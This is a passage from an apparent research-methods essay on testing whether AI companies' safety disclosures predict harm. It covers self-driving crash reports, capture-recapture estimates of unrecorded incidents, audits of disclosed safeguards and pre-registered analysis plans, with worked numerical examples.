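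Further changes are likely. On 18 November the governor published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of development, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown orders, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopts wider reporting, recorded incidents will jump even if harm stays the same, so a study that spans the change will need to treat the counts before and after it as separate series. A draft federal bill from June would replace the state laws with one national law, which would remove the remaining differences in dates.

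### Harm records that don't depend on openness

California and the federal road safety regulator already collect compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles, so researchers can study these vehicles without waiting for a law. California also has records of the miles the vehicles drive autonomously. Mengesha and colleagues put such filings in their top tier of evidence, direct measurement. They also put platforms' transparency reports there, but these are less useful here because each company writes its own.

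A researcher would score each self-driving car company's published safety documents once a year, for instance on how it supervises cars remotely or decides that a car is ready for a new city. The researcher would then compare those scores with collisions per mile in the following year. A company can't legally lower its count by leaving collisions unreported, and the per-mile rate adjusts for how much each company drives. The design still assumes that companies drive on similar roads and report to the same standard. One company may file a report for every scraped bumper while another files only when somebody complains. Counting only crashes with an injury would reduce this difference.

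It also leaves few companies and few crashes. Suppose one company has 18 collisions in 2 million miles (9 per million) and another has 6 in half a million (12 per million). The first company's rate is 25 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.30 to 1.89, so either company could be safer.

A researcher could also use these data to estimate how much openness and fame distort a study that relies on news. They would run the regression once on the compulsory reports and once on self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The first coefficient would measure roughly the link between documents and harm (βₕ). The second would also contain the link between documents and press coverage (βᵣ), so the difference between the two would estimate the distortion. The estimate would be rough, because Abraham and colleagues found only 75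 self-driving incidents in the database over 128 months, and none in 57 percent of those months. Applying it to chatbots would also assume that reporters treat chatbots and self-driving cars alike.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many of a second catch have marks. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to lists of events. If one database holds n₁ incidents, a second holds n₂, and m incidents appear in both, the estimated total is

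N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first database has 60 incidents and the second has 40, of which 24 are also in the first. The first database therefore contains 60 percent of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 60 percent of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two databases together contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 would have gone unrecorded.

Applied to each company separately, the method could correct for differences in recording, which no regression on a single database can do.

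| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| First database | 30 | 12 |
| Second database | 20 | 10 |
| In both | 10 | 2 |
| Different incidents on record | 40 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 60 |

P has twice as many recorded incidents as Q, but their estimated totals are equal. However, Q's estimate depends heavily on how many incidents appear in both databases. One more would lower it to 40, and one fewer would raise it to 120.

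The formula assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same newspapers. Suppose there were really 200 incidents in the first example, newspapers covered only half of them, and the two databases independently recorded 60 percent and 40 percent of the covered incidents. The databases would still hold 60 and 40 incidents with 24 in common, so the formula would still give 100, missing every incident that no newspaper covered. In general, shared sources increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

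Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a researcher fails to recognise 6 of the 24 shared incidents because one entry names the victim and the other names the product, the estimate rises from 100 to 133.

A researcher therefore needs lists from people who learn of incidents in different ways. Aviation has many such lists. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. For AI, court complaints or hospital records would be a better second list than another news database, although lawsuits often prompt news stories and vice versa. California could also match its confidential reports against the AI Incident Database and publish only the overlap.

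### Checking whether companies use what they disclose

An auditor can check whether a disclosed safeguard is in use. If a company says that a team reviews conversations about self-harm, the auditor might inspect the team's log from the previous month, or send test conversations and time the response. The auditor should select safeguards at random, because a company that picks its own will pick the best ones.

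The auditor should also look for measures that companies don't describe, to see whether silent companies use them less often. In the invented example at the start, 80 percent of the companies that described a review team had one, compared with 50 percent of silent companies. A study would need to check about 40 disclosed and 40 undisclosed measures to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large. With a dozen developers, that is six or seven checks each, although checks at the same company aren't fully independent. This study would be much smaller than any comparison with incidents, and it would test an assumption those comparisons rely on.

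An audit also keeps companies from scoring well just because their disclosures are well written. But if auditors compare each company only with its own promises, a company that keeps all 5 of its promises would score 100 percent, while one that keeps 40 of 50 would score 80. Researchers should instead count how many measures from a fixed list each company uses, which would give these companies 5 and 40. They can then include both the audited count and the coverage score in the regression on incidents. If the audited count predicts incidents and the coverage score adds nothing, disclosure matters only as a sign of practice.

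Laws are moving towards this kind of check. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they make sure staff follow their safety processes, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, but this only adds another description by the developer. Illinois will add outside auditors. California's governor has signed a bill on independent verification organisations (SB 813) and one creating a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). If auditors publish only a pass or a fail, researchers will learn little, since most developers will probably pass.

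This kind of audit can't show that a measure prevents harm. It also covers a limited period that a company can prepare for, so unannounced visits would give better data.

### Publishing the plan first

Researchers who test coverage scores make many choices that could change the result. They might pick one of three databases, count incidents by developer, by deployer or by every company involved, include all incidents or only severe ones, and use one of two indexes. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible analyses. If scores and incidents were unrelated and the 36 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent. The real chance is lower because the tests share data, but it is still far above 5 percent. This can mislead even honest researchers, because they may stop at the first analysis that makes sense to them, and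 significant results often seem to make sense.

Publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results removes most of this freedom. Chincholikar and Chawla did something similar by fixing in advance how they would read securities filings. For a study of coverage scores, the plan should specify the companies, the dated copies of the documents, the rule for assigning incidents to companies and the one regression that will serve as the main test. It should also state the smallest effect worth finding and commit the researchers to publishing a null result. The researchers can run other analyses if they label them as exploratory.

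A study plan is most convincing when it is fixed before the outcome happens. Researchers could score the documents that are public at the end of 2026, seal the scores, and count the incidents of 2027. They couldn't then adjust the checklist to fit the incidents, and companies couldn't have rewritten the scored documents in response to them. The weak point is that people coding the incidents may judge a company's failures more harshly if they know it scored badly. Software can remove company names from the reports before coders read them, but coders will still recognise the most famous cases.
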